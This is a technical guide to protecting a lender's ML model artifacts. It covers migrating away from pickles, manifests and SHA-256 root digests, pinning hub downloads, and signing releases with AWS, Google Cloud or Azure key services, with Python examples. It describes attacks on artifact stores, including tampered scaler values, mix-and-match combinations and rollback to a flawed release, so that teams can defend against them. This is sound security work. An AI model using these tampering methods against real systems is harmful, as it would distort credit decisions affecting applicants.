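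ONNX's *Discrepencies with StandardScaler* shows that converting a scaler and regression tree from scikit-learn to ONNX can change their predictions. The converter replaced the division *x* / *y* with the multiplication *x* × (1 / *y*), which is equal in algebra but can give a different result on a computer. On data designed to expose the problem, the largest difference between the two versions' predictions was 322. It fell to 0.00003 when the converted scaler divided in 64-bit numbers and both versions rounded only afterwards. Rounding the scaler's output only in scikit-learn wasn't enough in another ONNX example, where the largest difference stayed at 191. According to sdpython's *Float32 vs Float64*, scikit-learn 1.8 and later handle number types more consistently, so such differences are less common.

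**Functions in custom steps.** A Python function in a pipeline can go unnoticed until conversion to ONNX fails. In ONNX's *Issues with FunctionTransformer*, a step computes the percentage growth from one column to another, 100 × (*a* − *b*) / *b*. The conversion fails because the converter can't translate arbitrary Python code. To fix this, someone must turn the function into a class and write a converter that expresses the formula with ONNX's subtraction, division and multiplication. skops can't store a custom function either, though it can store references to most NumPy functions, such as the square root.

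The server needs a custom function only if that function runs on new records. Since version 1.5, scikit-learn's imputer can use a custom function to compute its fill value. That function runs only during training, so the JSON file needs just the resulting number. The growth formula runs on every new record, so for a JSON export the team has to add it to the server's reviewed code and test it like the other steps.

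### Why a JSON file still needs protection

An attacker who can edit the JSON file can change loan decisions, as with the altered scaler above. The server can reject impossible values, such as a scale of zero, a missing category or an infinite mean. It should do the same for safetensors files, which can contain NaN and infinity because Hugging Face doesn't check the numbers in an array. But a mean of 43 instead of 40 is plausible, and only a comparison with the original file reveals the change.

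Plain text makes changes easier to review. If the team keeps the JSON file in version control, a colleague can see that the mean has changed. But the review works only if the colleague and the server read the same values. A JSON file can contain the name "mean" twice, and Python's parser silently keeps the last value, while another tool might show the first. Trail of Bits (2023) listed loosely specified JSON behavior as a finding in its review of safetensors because parsers can disagree in this way. The server's loader should reject duplicate names, and the team should hash and sign the file's exact bytes.

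### Replacing old pickles

If the team still has the training data and the script, the safest way to replace an old pickle is to fit the steps again and export the new values without opening the old file. For the lender's scaler this takes seconds, and anyone can check the result against the five incomes. The scikit-learn documentation also suggests retraining when the library version changes.

Sometimes the data or the script no longer exists, and someone has to load the pickle to get the values out. Conversion tools also load the pickle. `skops convert` does so in the ordinary way and, according to skops, should be used only on files that people trust absolutely. Trail of Bits found that the tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors was also vulnerable to arbitrary code execution. If an attacker tampered with the pickle years ago, their code could run during conversion, perhaps on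 an engineer's laptop with access to the whole artifact store.

The first conversion should therefore run in isolation:

1. Copy the pickle to a disposable virtual machine with no network connection, no passwords and a single output folder. A container is weaker protection because it shares the host's operating-system kernel.
2. Install the versions of Python and the libraries that created the file. XGBoost gives the same advice for its own old pickles: load them in the original version, then save the model in the stable format.
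3. Load the pickle and export its values as JSON. Run the test set through the old steps and save the results as plain numbers.
4. Copy out only the JSON file and the numbers, then delete the machine.
5. On a normal machine, check the JSON file's structure and ranges, rebuild the steps from trusted code and run the equivalence test.

Isolation protects the rest of the company, but it doesn't make the output trustworthy. Malicious code in the pickle could write a false mean to the JSON file and produce matching test results, so the equivalence test would pass. The team needs evidence from outside the pickle, such as predictions the production system logged before the suspected tampering, or a mean recomputed from whatever training data survives.

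Gilkarov and Dubin (2025), in *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense*, propose a way to clean untrusted pickles. Their loader permits only chosen combinations of functions and arguments. An ordinary restricted loader rejects the whole file if it calls a forbidden function, but theirs can recover the safe parts and save them as a new pickle or a safetensors file. They report that it disarmed 100% of the attacks in their tests, which included real malware from Hugging Face. An attack designed to evade the loader could still get past it, so it is best to use it inside the isolated machine. The loader also doesn't correct values that an attacker has altered, such as a mean, because it only removes code.

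After the new files have replaced the old pickle in production, the team should delete the pickle from the artifact store, along with copies in caches, mirrors and container images. Otherwise, a rollback or a forgotten nightly job may load it again. The team should also remove the code that loads it. If the server looks for `scaler.json` and falls back to `scaler.pkl`, an attacker with write access can delete `scaler.json` and upload their own `scaler.pkl`. A lender that has to keep the old file to explain past decisions should store it in an offline archive that no production system can read.

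## Hashing artifacts and keeping the expected values safe

If an attacker changes the debt mean in the lender's scaler from 0.30 to 0.50, the file's digest changes too. The server can detect this only by comparing the file's digest with the correct one, which it must get from somewhere the attacker can't edit. Deciding what the digests should cover and where to keep them takes more thought than computing them, which takes only a few lines of code.

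### What SHA-256 guarantees

There are 2²⁵⁶ possible SHA-256 digests and far more possible files, so some files must share a digest. SHA-256 still protects artifacts because such files are so hard to find.

To replace the lender's scaler unnoticed, an attacker needs a different file with the same digest. Each random attempt has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of success, so this takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Finding a collision, which is any two files with the same digest, is much easier because each new file could match any earlier one. There are about *n*²/2 pairs among *n* files, so 2¹²⁸ files give about 2²⁵⁵ pairs, enough for a fair chance of a match.

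NIST's *Hash Functions*, from the US standards agency, gives formulas for the strength of each approved function. For a lender with a 40 KB scaler and an 8 GB model, they work out as follows:

| Attacker's task | Work with SHA-256 | Work with SHA-1, an older function |
|---|---|---|
| Find any two files with the same digest | 2¹²⁸ | Less than 2⁸⁰ |
| Match the digest of the 40 KB scaler | About 2²⁴⁷ | About 2¹⁵¹ |
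| Match the digest of the 8 GB model | About 2²²⁹ | About 2¹³³ |

The last two rows are below 2²⁵⁶ and 2¹⁶⁰ because the hash function processes a file in blocks, and an attacker can try to match any of the intermediate results, which are more numerous in a long file. The reduction makes no practical difference. A computer that tried 10²¹ files a second would need about 11 billion years for 2¹²⁸ attempts, but only 20 minutes for 2⁸⁰.

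Collisions matter when someone outside the team creates the file. A supplier could prepare a harmless tokenizer and a harmful one with the same digest, submit the harmless one for review and deliver the other later. If the team made the file itself, an attacker has to match its existing digest, which is much harder than creating two files that match. SHA-1 doesn't resist collisions, so it is unsuitable for files from outsiders, and NIST disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013. SHA-256 is strong enough for both cases.

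### Hash the saved file, not the object

Saving the same scaler twice can produce two different files. Python treats `{"mean": 40.0, "scale": 10.0}` and `{"scale": 10.0, "mean": 40.0}` as equal, but by default its JSON module writes entries in the order the program added them, so the digests differ. A pickle file's bytes also depend on the version of the pickle format, and a set of category names can come out in a different order each time Python starts. Formats that use ZIP archives, such as skops, can record the save time.

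The team should save each artifact once, hash that file and copy it unchanged to wherever it is needed. If the build system loads the scaler and saves it again, the new file may not match the digest from the training job, even though every value is the same. Git can also cause a mismatch by converting the line endings of a JSON or vocabulary file on a Windows machine.

Hashing the loaded object instead would be unsafe, because a malicious pickle would already have run its code by then.

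### One manifest for the whole release

A release contains several files, so the team needs a list of them with the digest of each, called a *manifest*. The procedure has five steps:

1. Copy the files of the release into an empty folder and list everything there, including hidden files and subfolders.
2. Write each file's path relative to that folder, with forward slashes, so that Windows and Linux machines produce the same names.
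3. Record the size and SHA-256 digest of each file.
4. Write the release version and these entries in a fixed order with fixed spacing.
5. Hash the manifest itself. The result is the *root digest*.

This code does steps 2 to 5 for a folder (it needs Python 3.11 or later):

```python
import hashlib
import json
import re
from pathlib import Path

def build_manifest(folder, version):
    base = Path(folder)
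    files = {}
    for path in base.rglob("*"):
        name = path.relative_to(base).as_posix()
        if path.is_symlink() or not (path.is_file() or path.is_dir()):
            raise ValueError(f"not an ordinary file or folder: {name}")
        if path.is_dir():
            continue
        if not re.fullmatch(r"[a-z0-9._/-]+", name):
            raise ValueError(f"name not allowed: {name}")
        with open(path, "rb") as f:
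            digest = hashlib.file_digest(f, "sha256").hexdigest()
        files[name] = {"sha256": digest, "size": path.stat().st_size}
    return {"version": version, "files": files}

def root_digest(manifest):
    data = json.dumps(manifest, sort_keys=True, separators=(",", ":"))
    return hashlib.sha256(data.encode("ascii")).hexdigest()

def check_release(folder, version, expected_root):
    if root_digest(build_manifest(folder, version)) != expected_root:
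        raise ValueError("the release does not match its root digest")
```

For a small release, the manifest might look like this, with line breaks added and invented, shortened digests:

```
{"files": {
   "model.json":         {"sha256": "9c41…", "size": 2310},
   "preprocessing.json": {"sha256": "e07b…", "size": 99},
   "schema.json":        {"sha256": "51fd…", "size": 412}},
 "version": 2}
```

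Changing one byte of `preprocessing.json` changes its digest, which changes the manifest and therefore the root digest, so the 64-character root digest identifies the whole release. The manifest has to stay outside the folder because otherwise the code would try to include the manifest's digest in the manifest itself.

The code accepts only lowercase letters, digits and a few punctuation marks in file names. It excludes capitals because some systems treat `Scaler.json` and `scaler.json` as the same file, and accented letters because Unicode can represent the same letter in more than one way, so two names that look identical can differ in their bytes.

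A manifest lists a separate digest for each named file. Joining the files and hashing the result would be simpler, but it would lose the boundaries between them, so an attacker could move the last line of one file to the start of the next without changing the digest.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition on AI security, also recommends one manifest for all of a model's files, including its tokenizers and configuration. It suggests a root digest so that other documents can refer to the model by a single value. The team can then sign the manifest using a standard format from OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security.

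According to The Update Framework's *Security*, which describes a design for secure software updates, an attacker can answer a download request with an endless stream of data until the disk or memory is full. A client that knows the file's expected size can stop the download once it exceeds that size.

### Links, extra files and missing files

A symbolic link is a file name that points to another location. If `scaler.json` is a link to a shared folder, someone who can write to that folder can change the scaler without touching the release. The code above rejects links. The signing library from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, also rejects them unless the user allows them (Sigstore, *model_signing.hashing*).

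This rule can cause trouble with files from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes a `blobs` folder that holds the actual files, and the folder for each downloaded version normally contains links to them. The team should copy the actual files into the release folder, not the links.

A check that verifies only the files listed in the manifest misses any other files in the folder. For example, if the server looks for `scaler.pkl` before `scaler.json`, an attacker can add a malicious `scaler.pkl`, and every listed file will still have the right digest. `check_release` prevents this by building a new manifest from everything in the folder, so an extra file changes the root digest.

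A missing file can be just as harmful, since a server that can't find `schema.json` might skip its range checks and keep running. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) shows that verification of a language model fails after someone deletes its `config.json`.

Most tools let users exclude files. By default, Sigstore's library ignores Git files, such as `.gitattributes`, and users can choose to ignore others, such as a README. Ignoring a folder also ignores everything inside it, so an attacker can add files there without changing the manifest. The safest approach is to copy only the necessary files into the release folder and exclude nothing.

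A check can also fail when nobody has tampered with the files. Git LFS, an extension to Git, stores large files separately and leaves a short text file, called a pointer, in place of each one. A team that hashes the pointers instead of the actual files gets a mismatch. IBM's *Signature verification*, the instructions for its Granite models, therefore tells users to download the actual files first and make sure that none have been added, removed or changed.

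### How long hashing takes

A server that hashes 1 GB of data per second takes 40 microseconds to hash a 40 KB scaler and 8 seconds to hash an 8 GB model. Hashing time is therefore no reason to skip hashing the preprocessing artifacts, even if the team hesitates to hash the model.

The eight seconds needed to hash the 8 GB model on one core matter more when servers start often. SHA-256 processes a file in sequence, with each block depending on the result of the previous one, so several cores can't split the work of computing one digest. They can hash different files at the same time, and Sigstore's library can also divide a large file into 1 GB shards and list a digest for each. Eight cores could then check the model in about one second if the disk can supply 8 GB per second. A disk that reads 2 GB per second would still need four seconds.

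Shards make the manifest longer, and the signer and verifier must use the same shard size, because different pieces have different digests. The amount of data a program reads at once doesn't affect the digest, so it can hash a file of any size by reading 1 MB at a time, as Sigstore's library does by default. This contradicts Red Hat's argument that checking one signature over a whole model requires loading everything into memory.

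Fast hashing also helps an attacker if the server compares only the first eight characters of a digest, as people often do when they check by eye. Eight hexadecimal characters have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. At 1 GB per second, one core can hash 25,000 versions of the 40 KB scaler every second, each with slightly different spacing in the JSON. It would find a match in about two days on average, and shortcuts can make the search faster. The server should compare all 64 characters.

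### Where to keep the expected digest

The most common mistake is to store the expected digest beside the artifact, for example in a file called `scaler.json.sha256`. Anyone who can replace the scaler can usually replace this file too. An attacker can then edit the scaler's mean and overwrite the old digest with a new one, and the server's check will still pass.

Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for applications that use language models, has a verification command that reads the expected values from `checklist.chk` in the model's folder. This can detect an incomplete download or a failing disk, but not tampering by an attacker who can write to the folder.

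Storing the expected values on another machine protects only against attackers who can't reach that machine. hanouticelina (2025) proposed a command for Hugging Face's software that compares files in the local cache with digests on the hub. The command would detect a tokenizer edited in the cache, but if an attacker has taken over the publisher's account, the hub supplies both the altered file and its digest.

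The account that can write artifacts should therefore have no way to change the expected digests. A team has three better places for them:

| Place | Who can change the expected digest | Work for each release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the artifact | Anyone who can change the artifact | None | Detects only accidents |
| Reviewed source code | Someone who can get a change past review or alter the server's build | A code change and a new deployment | Slow for teams that retrain often |
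| Deployment configuration | Anyone who can edit the configuration | A configuration change | More people and automatic tools may have access than to the source code |
| Signed manifest | Someone who can use the signing key or replace the servers' public key | One signature | An old manifest keeps a valid signature |

For a lender that releases a model four times a year, the simplest choice is to put the version and root digest in reviewed source code. This requires no signing system, and the code's history shows who approved each release. The server also rejects an old release, because its root digest doesn't match the current one in the code.

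A reviewer can't tell whether a release is genuine by looking at its 64-character digest. If a build program proposes the digest and the reviewer approves it without checking, an attacker who controls the build program can get a malicious release approved. The reviewer should compare the digest with one that came directly from the training job, and look at the changed values in the JSON files. These checks don't help if the attacker controls the training job.

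A team that retrains every night will probably prefer signed manifests. The servers then need only the public key and rules about which signer and version to accept, and these can stay in the deployment configuration. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes such a setup for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs on many servers, in which the configuration lists the locations of the model and its signature and the identity of the expected signer. Each new model needs a new signature, but the expected signer can stay the same.

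### Pinning a download from a hub

A team that uses somebody else's tokenizer has to know which version it is getting. Model and dataset repositories on Hugging Face use Git, which records each saved state of a repository as a *commit* with a 40-character identifier. Most users download from `main`, a branch name that refers to the newest commit, so the same code can fetch a different tokenizer after the repository is updated.

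A version label such as `v1.0.0` looks more permanent, but someone with access to the repository can move it to another commit. Bandit's *B615*, a rule in a program that searches Python code for security problems, lists both `main` and `v1.0.0` as unsafe and asks for a commit identifier instead:

```python
from huggingface_hub import snapshot_download

folder = snapshot_download(
    "example-org/credit-tokenizer",
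    revision="0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef01234567",
)
```

The team should use all 40 characters, because Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* recognizes only the full form as a commit identifier.

Git computes a commit's identifier with SHA-1 from the commit's author, date and message, the identifiers of earlier commits, and the names and digests of all the files. For a large file in Git LFS, Git hashes a pointer that contains the SHA-256 digest of the file's contents. The identifier therefore covers every file in the commit, but not Python libraries or code that the model's configuration fetches from another repository.

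Pinning also protects against an attacker who takes over an abandoned account name. The attacker's new repository doesn't contain the old commit, so the download fails instead of delivering the attacker's file. The download also fails if the author deletes the repository, so the team should keep its own copy.

Asking for a particular commit doesn't prove that the hub sent the right bytes, so someone has to compute the digests and compare them. The commit identifier and small files such as tokenizer settings also depend on SHA-1. After reviewing the download, the team should build its own SHA-256 manifest and use that for every later check.

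This is the only option for files in Hugging Face's *buckets*, which store checkpoints and logs. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes buckets as changeable and without version history, so they have no commits to pin.

Programs often download a configuration, a tokenizer and a model in separate steps. If each step downloads from `main` and the author publishes an update in between, the program can end up with an old tokenizer and a new model. An answer in the Hugging Face forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* explains that each remote download follows the revision the user requested, while `snapshot_download` finds the exact commit once and uses it for all the files.

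### Combining genuine files from different releases

An attacker can create such a mixture on purpose. Suppose the mean income was 50,000 when the lender trained version 1 of its two-input model and 70,000 when it trained version 2. For simplicity, assume that nothing else changed. Both versions compute the score as *z*(income) − 1.5 × *z*(debt ratio), with a standard deviation of 20,000 for income, and a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10 for debt ratio.

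The server keeps a list of approved digests and accepts any file whose digest is on it. The list includes the scalers and models of both versions, because the lender wants to be able to go back to version 1. An attacker with write access to the artifact store copies the version 1 scaler over the version 2 scaler. An applicant who earns 50,000 and has a debt ratio of 0.25 now gets a different decision:

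| | Version 2 scaler, version 2 model | Version 1 scaler, version 2 model |
|---|---|---|
| Scaler's digest on the approved list? | Yes | Yes |
| Model's digest on the approved list? | Yes | Yes |
| *z*(income) | −1 | 0 |
| *z*(debt ratio) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Score | −1 + 0.75 = −0.25 | 0 + 0.75 = 0.75 |
| Repayment probability | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

Every applicant's score rises by 20,000 / 20,000 = 1. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed as in the version 2 scaler, the approval rate goes from 50% to about 71%. The attacker didn't have to write a malicious file, break SHA-256 or steal a key.

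The Update Framework calls combining files from different releases a *mix-and-match attack*. Signing each file separately doesn't prevent it, because every file still has a genuine signature. Red Hat makes the same point about signed model files, and CoSAI warns of "integrity drift". With six files and ten versions of each, there are a million possible combinations, of which the team has tested and released only ten.

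A manifest for the whole release records which files belong together. The version 1 manifest lists the old scaler and model, and the version 2 manifest lists the new ones. If a folder mixes files from the two versions, the server computes a root digest that matches neither manifest and refuses to load the files. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* describes the same idea for software updates, where one signed list of versions stops an attacker from combining files that were never in the repository together.

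The check works just as well against accidents. If a deployment copies the new model but fails before copying the new scaler, the server gets the same mixture the attacker made and refuses it.

During a gradual rollout, the lender may need to accept the root digests of both versions for a few days. A folder that mixes files from the two versions still matches neither digest, but an attacker could restore all of version 1 and pass the check. The lender should remove the old root digest once the rollout is complete, and add it back through the normal review if it needs to return to version 1.

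Some releases offer the same model in several formats, and a server may need only one of them. CoSAI allows the server to check only the files it uses, which saves time when the others are large. The server can do this safely if it first verifies the complete manifest against the root digest or a signature, then takes every expected digest from that manifest. It should copy the files it needs into an empty folder and confirm that nothing else is there. It must also load the same bytes it hashed, because an attacker might change a file between the check and the load.

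## Signing a release with a key-management service

For a lender that retrains every night, signing each release is more practical than adding its root digest to reviewed source code. To get a false scaler accepted, an attacker then needs the private key or permission to use it. A key-management service protects the key itself. Three widely used ones are AWS KMS from Amazon Web Services, Cloud KMS from Google Cloud and Azure Key Vault from Microsoft. The procedure is much the same in each:

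1. Create a signing key inside the service, with no way to export it.
2. Allow only the release job, the program that publishes releases, to sign with it.
3. Write a short statement that describes the release and contains its root digest.
4. Send the statement or its digest to the service, and store the signature with the release.
5. Give the servers the public key by a route that doesn't pass through the artifact store.
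6. On each server, check the signature, then the statement, then the files.

### A key that only the release job can use

The team should let the service generate the key, because an imported key has existed elsewhere and someone may have kept a copy. According to AWS's *Asymmetric keys in Amazon KMS*, AWS generates its key pairs in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices for holding keys. Google Cloud lets the customer choose between software and hardware protection, but nobody can change that choice once the key exists.

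Azure Key Vault has no export operation, but Microsoft describes two similar operations. One makes a backup of the key that works only inside the service, though an insider might use it to move the key to a vault with looser permissions. The other releases the key to approved code in a specially isolated environment. The release job needs neither operation, so the team should not grant it permission for either.

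These are the settings and operations that matter for signing:

| | AWS KMS | Google Cloud KMS | Azure Key Vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of key | Usage `SIGN_VERIFY` | Purpose `ASYMMETRIC_SIGN` | RSA or elliptic-curve key |
| Operation that signs | `Sign` | `asymmetricSign` | `sign` |
| Permission to sign | `kms:Sign` | `cloudkms.cryptoKeyVersions.useToSign` | `sign` |
| What the caller sends | Up to 4,096 bytes, or a digest | Data or a digest, depending on the algorithm | A digest |
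| Operation that returns the public key | `GetPublicKey` | `getPublicKey` | `get` |
| Operation that checks a signature | `Verify` | None | `verify` |

Only the release job should have permission to sign, since the training job, the servers and individual engineers don't need it. However, anyone who can edit the key's access policy can give themselves permission, and anyone who can edit the release job's script can make it sign anything. The lender should keep the key in a separate cloud account, run by people who don't build models, and require a second person to approve changes to the release job. AWS lets a job in one account use a key in another. Azure controls access to keys per vault, so the signing key should have its own vault.

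AWS also offers a dry run, which tests whether a request would succeed without creating a signature. A dry run from the training account should fail for lack of permission. A dry run from the release job should return `DryRunOperationException`, an error which means that the real request would have worked.

The service cannot check a release, because it receives only a short statement or a 32-byte digest. The release job should therefore fetch the files and compute the digests itself, rather than accept a digest from whoever started the job. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, since an insider could alter the files after training and before publication. The training job could sign its output with a different key, and the release job could reject any files without that signature.

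### What to sign

The release job could sign the whole manifest, but AWS's *Sign* limits a message to 4,096 bytes. At about 110 bytes per file, a manifest of 38 files is already too long. The lender can sign a short statement like this one instead, shown here with line breaks and an invented, shortened digest:

```
{"environment": "production",
 "expires": "2027-01-31T00:00:00+00:00",
 "name": "credit-model",
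 "root_digest": "4be2…",
 "version": 12}
```

With the full digest and no extra spaces, the statement takes 182 bytes. The root digest ties it to the exact files. The name stops an attacker from giving the credit server a signed release of the lender's fraud model. The environment matters because teams often sign test releases too, and one of these might approve nearly everyone so that testers can see the later steps of an application. The version and the expiry date limit how long an attacker can reuse an old release.

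This function signs the statement with AWS KMS:

```python
import hashlib
import json
import boto3

def sign_statement(statement, key_id):
    data = json.dumps(statement, sort_keys=True,
                      separators=(",", ":")).encode("ascii")
    reply = boto3.client("kms").sign(
        KeyId=key_id,
        Message=hashlib.sha256(data).digest(),
        MessageType="DIGEST",
        SigningAlgorithm="ECDSA_SHA_256",
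    )
    return data, reply["Signature"]
```

The release job should save both returned values unchanged, because the signature is valid only for the statement's exact bytes. Both files can go in the same artifact store as the release, since an attacker who edits the statement can't make a new signature for it. They must stay outside the release folder because an extra file there would change the root digest.

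`key_id` should be the key's full identifier. AWS also accepts an alias, but an administrator can point an alias at another key. Before publishing, the release job should check the new signature with the public key that the servers hold. This catches a wrong key, wrong algorithm or hashing mistake before 200 servers reject the release.

### Hashing the statement exactly once

ECDSA and RSA-PSS, two common signature algorithms, hash the message and then sign the digest. Either the caller or the service can do the hashing, and many errors come from confusion about which one does. In the function above, the release job hashes the statement and sets `MessageType="DIGEST"` so that AWS does not hash it again. Without that setting, AWS treats the digest as an ordinary message and hashes it.

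Writing *H* for SHA-256 and *s* for the statement, the possibilities with AWS are:

| The release job sends | `MessageType` | The key signs | A server that hashes *s* once |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | `RAW` | *H*(*s*) | Accepts |
| *H*(*s*) | `DIGEST` | *H*(*s*) | Accepts |
| *H*(*s*) | `RAW`, or left out | *H*(*H*(*s*)) | Rejects |
| *s* | `DIGEST` | Nothing, because 182 bytes is the wrong length | Gets no signature |

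Hashing twice is more a nuisance than a danger. The signature is genuine, but standard tools reject it. A team might work around this by making its servers hash twice too, but ordinary programs such as OpenSSL still couldn't check the release.

AWS warns that using `DIGEST` with an unhashed message can compromise security. The length check catches a 182-byte statement, but a 32-byte message would pass. Suppose the lender's signing program also accepts 32-byte request numbers from other programs and signs them as if they were digests. An attacker could compute the digest of a malicious statement and submit it as a request number, and the resulting signature would be valid for the malicious statement.

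The services can check a digest's length but not which hash function produced it. Google Cloud's *Creating and validating digital signatures* explains that a digest from Keccak, another hash function, works with a SHA-256 key because it has the same length. A wrongly encoded digest can also pass the length check. A SHA-256 digest written in hexadecimal is 64 characters long, so AWS rejects it as a SHA-256 digest, but accepts it and signs the hexadecimal text if the algorithm expects a 64-byte SHA-512 digest.

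In *Verifying signature with Cloud KMS* (2021), a developer asks why a signature from Google's service passes when checked against the original message, while his local signatures pass when checked against the hash. His local code hashed the message, then passed the hash to a signing function that hashed it again. The checking code did the same, so the two mistakes cancelled out. A test that uses the same code to sign and to check can't find this error, so the lender should check at least one signature with a separate tool. Azure avoids part of the problem because its service never hashes content, so the application always sends a digest.

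### Choosing an algorithm

| Algorithm | AWS KMS | Google Cloud KMS | Azure Key Vault | Signature size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-PSS, 3,072-bit key | Yes | Yes, recommended | Yes | 384 bytes |
| ECDSA, P-256 curve | Yes | Yes, recommended | Yes | 64 to 72 bytes |
| Ed25519 | Yes | Software keys only | Not listed | 64 bytes |
| ML-DSA | Yes | Software keys only | Not listed | 2,420 to 4,627 bytes |

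The Azure column is based on Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China. ECDSA is a sensible default for the lender because all three services support it with hardware protection and its signatures are small. RSA-PSS is a good alternative if some servers' software can't verify ECDSA signatures. AWS prefers RSA-PSS to the older RSA scheme, PKCS #1 v1.5, which it keeps for compatibility.

Ed25519 normally signs the whole message rather than a digest, which is easy with a 182-byte statement. AWS has a variant that accepts a digest, but the service hashes that digest again, so verification code must account for the second hash.

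ML-DSA is a newer algorithm designed to resist quantum computers, which could one day break the other three. Quantum resistance is less urgent for signatures than for encryption. Someone who records an encrypted file today could read it in 2040, but a signature forged in 2040 is useful only if someone still trusts today's key. The lender's releases expire within months, and it can replace the servers' public key at any time. ML-DSA makes more sense for a device that will rely on one built-in key for 15 years, or for signatures that must still prove in 2040 which model rejected an applicant. Google Cloud doesn't yet offer hardware protection for ML-DSA keys.

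AWS and Google return ECDSA signatures in a format called DER, while Azure follows a web standard that puts the signature's two numbers side by side in 64 bytes. Verification code written for one format will reject a valid signature in the other, so a team that switches to or from Azure has to convert the signatures.

Price shouldn't be the deciding factor. AWS charges $1 a month for a key and, in its example for elliptic-curve keys, $0.15 per 10,000 signatures. Signing twelve releases a year therefore costs about $12, nearly all of it for keeping the key. At the rates in Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service pricing*, an elliptic-curve key costs about $0.06 a month in software and $2.50 in hardware. A company can also rent dedicated hardware modules, but two cost $2,380.80 a month in AWS's example, which is hard to justify for one signature a month.

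### Checking the signature on the server

The server needs the statement, the signature, the public key and its own rules about which releases to accept:

```python
import json
from datetime import datetime, timezone
from cryptography.hazmat.primitives import hashes
from cryptography.hazmat.primitives.asymmetric import ec
from cryptography.hazmat.primitives.serialization import load_der_public_key

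def check_statement(data, signature, public_key, name, environment,
                    minimum_version, longest_validity):
    key = load_der_public_key(public_key)
    key.verify(signature, data, ec.ECDSA(hashes.SHA256()))

    s = json.loads(data)
    now = datetime.now(timezone.utc)
    expires = datetime.fromisoformat(s["expires"])
    if s["name"] != name or s["environment"] != environment:
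        raise ValueError("this release is meant for another system")
    if s["version"] < minimum_version:
        raise ValueError("this release is too old")
    if not now < expires <= now + longest_validity:
        raise ValueError("the expiry date is past or too far ahead")
    return s["version"], s["root_digest"]
```

`key.verify` hashes the statement once and raises an error if the signature doesn't match, so the server never reads an unsigned statement. The algorithm is fixed in the code. If the server read the algorithm's name from a file beside the signature, an attacker could try to make the server use a weaker algorithm. The server then passes the version and root digest to `check_release`, the function that compares a folder with its root digest.

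The public key has to reach the servers separately from the artifacts, so that an attacker with access to the artifact store can't replace it. For example, two people can each download the key from the KMS and compare the digests of their copies, then add the key to the servers' configuration through a reviewed change.

After that, the servers can check the signature themselves and don't need the KMS. Suppose the lender has 200 servers that each restart 20 times a day. Checking the signature locally at every start would avoid 4,000 KMS calls a day.

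Google Cloud doesn't check signatures for its customers, so they must do it themselves with the public key and a tool such as OpenSSL. Microsoft recommends checking signatures locally for the best performance. According to Microsoft's *verify*, the company's own checking operation is a convenience for programs that have a reference to the key but not the public key.

Checking signatures online would cost $1.80 a month for 120,000 calls if AWS charges as much for a check as for a signature. AWS's *Request quotas* lists a default limit of 1,000 calls a second for all elliptic-curve keys in an account and region. All 200 servers could therefore restart in the same second, unless each had to check six separately signed files, which would take 1,200 calls.

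Dependence on the service is the bigger drawback. If the KMS is unreachable for an hour, about 167 restarts fail. An engineer under pressure may then switch off the check, which would help an attacker. The same dependence lets the lender disable the key in one place, so that every later online check fails. Servers that check offline keep accepting old signatures until someone removes the public key from their configuration.

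A KMS can also hold the secret key for message authentication codes (MACs). The lender can then let the servers check tags but not create them, which is impossible when each server has its own copy of the secret. The three arrangements compare as follows:

| | Signature, offline check | Signature, KMS check | MAC, KMS check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a day for 200 servers | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| What the server needs | Public key | Network and permission to check | Network and permission to check |
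| Effect of a KMS outage | None | Servers can't start | Servers can't start |
| Can an outside auditor check it? | Yes, with the public key | Yes, with the public key | Only with access to the KMS |
| Effect of one wrong permission on a server | None if the server can't reach the KMS | The server may be able to sign | The server may be able to create tags |

MAC operations have higher limits than signatures. AWS allows 10,000 to 100,000 a second, depending on the region, in a quota shared with encryption. Google Cloud's *Quotas* lists a default of 3 million units a minute. A hardware MAC operation uses 100 units and a P-256 signature uses 4,500, so the default allows 30,000 MAC operations or 666 signatures a minute. These limits hardly matter for releases, and a signature that can be checked offline is the better choice. A MAC suits data that one company creates and checks thousands of times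 a second.

### When an attacker puts an old release back

A release's signature stays valid after a newer version replaces it. Suppose the imputer in version 11 of the lender's release mistakenly filled in 0.10 for a missing debt ratio instead of 0.30, so applicants could get a loan much more easily by leaving the field empty. Version 12 restored the right value.

An attacker with write access to the artifact store can restore version 11 with its manifest, statement and signature. The files match the manifest, the manifest matches the root digest, and the signature is genuine. A server that checks only these things loads version 11, and the attacker's friends can then apply for loans with an empty debt field. This is a *rollback attack*, and it requires neither the signing key nor a new file.

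Requiring a minimum version stops an attacker from making a server load an older release. If the server's configuration requires version 12 or later, `check_statement` rejects version 11 before the server opens any of its files. The minimum has to be stored where the attacker can't edit it, so it belongs with the public key and not in the artifact store. A server could instead record the highest version it has loaded, but many companies replace their servers with fresh copies at every deployment, and the new copies wouldn't have that record.

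Someone has to raise the minimum version after each release. For nightly releases, a program can do it, provided it can only raise the number. An attacker who takes over this program could set the minimum to 9,999 and stop the servers from starting, which would be a serious outage but wouldn't make the servers accept a false release. During a gradual rollout, the minimum has to stay at the older version until every server has the new one.

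Expiry dates work without any change to the servers, but they are less exact. If the lender releases every 91 days and each statement is valid for 120, the old release remains acceptable for 29 days after its replacement. Nightly releases that are valid for a week leave about seven acceptable releases at any time. A shorter validity period leaves fewer, but the servers can't restart if training fails for longer than that period. The release job can prevent this by signing a new statement for the same files with a later expiry date.

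Expiry also helps when an attacker hides a new release from the servers instead of restoring an old one. If the servers check only a minimum version, and nobody has raised it yet, they will keep loading the old release indefinitely. An expiry date makes them eventually refuse it, and someone then investigates. The check works only if the server's clock is right. A server that has been running for five months may still be using a release that expired after it was loaded, so it should repeat the check every day and alert someone if it fails.

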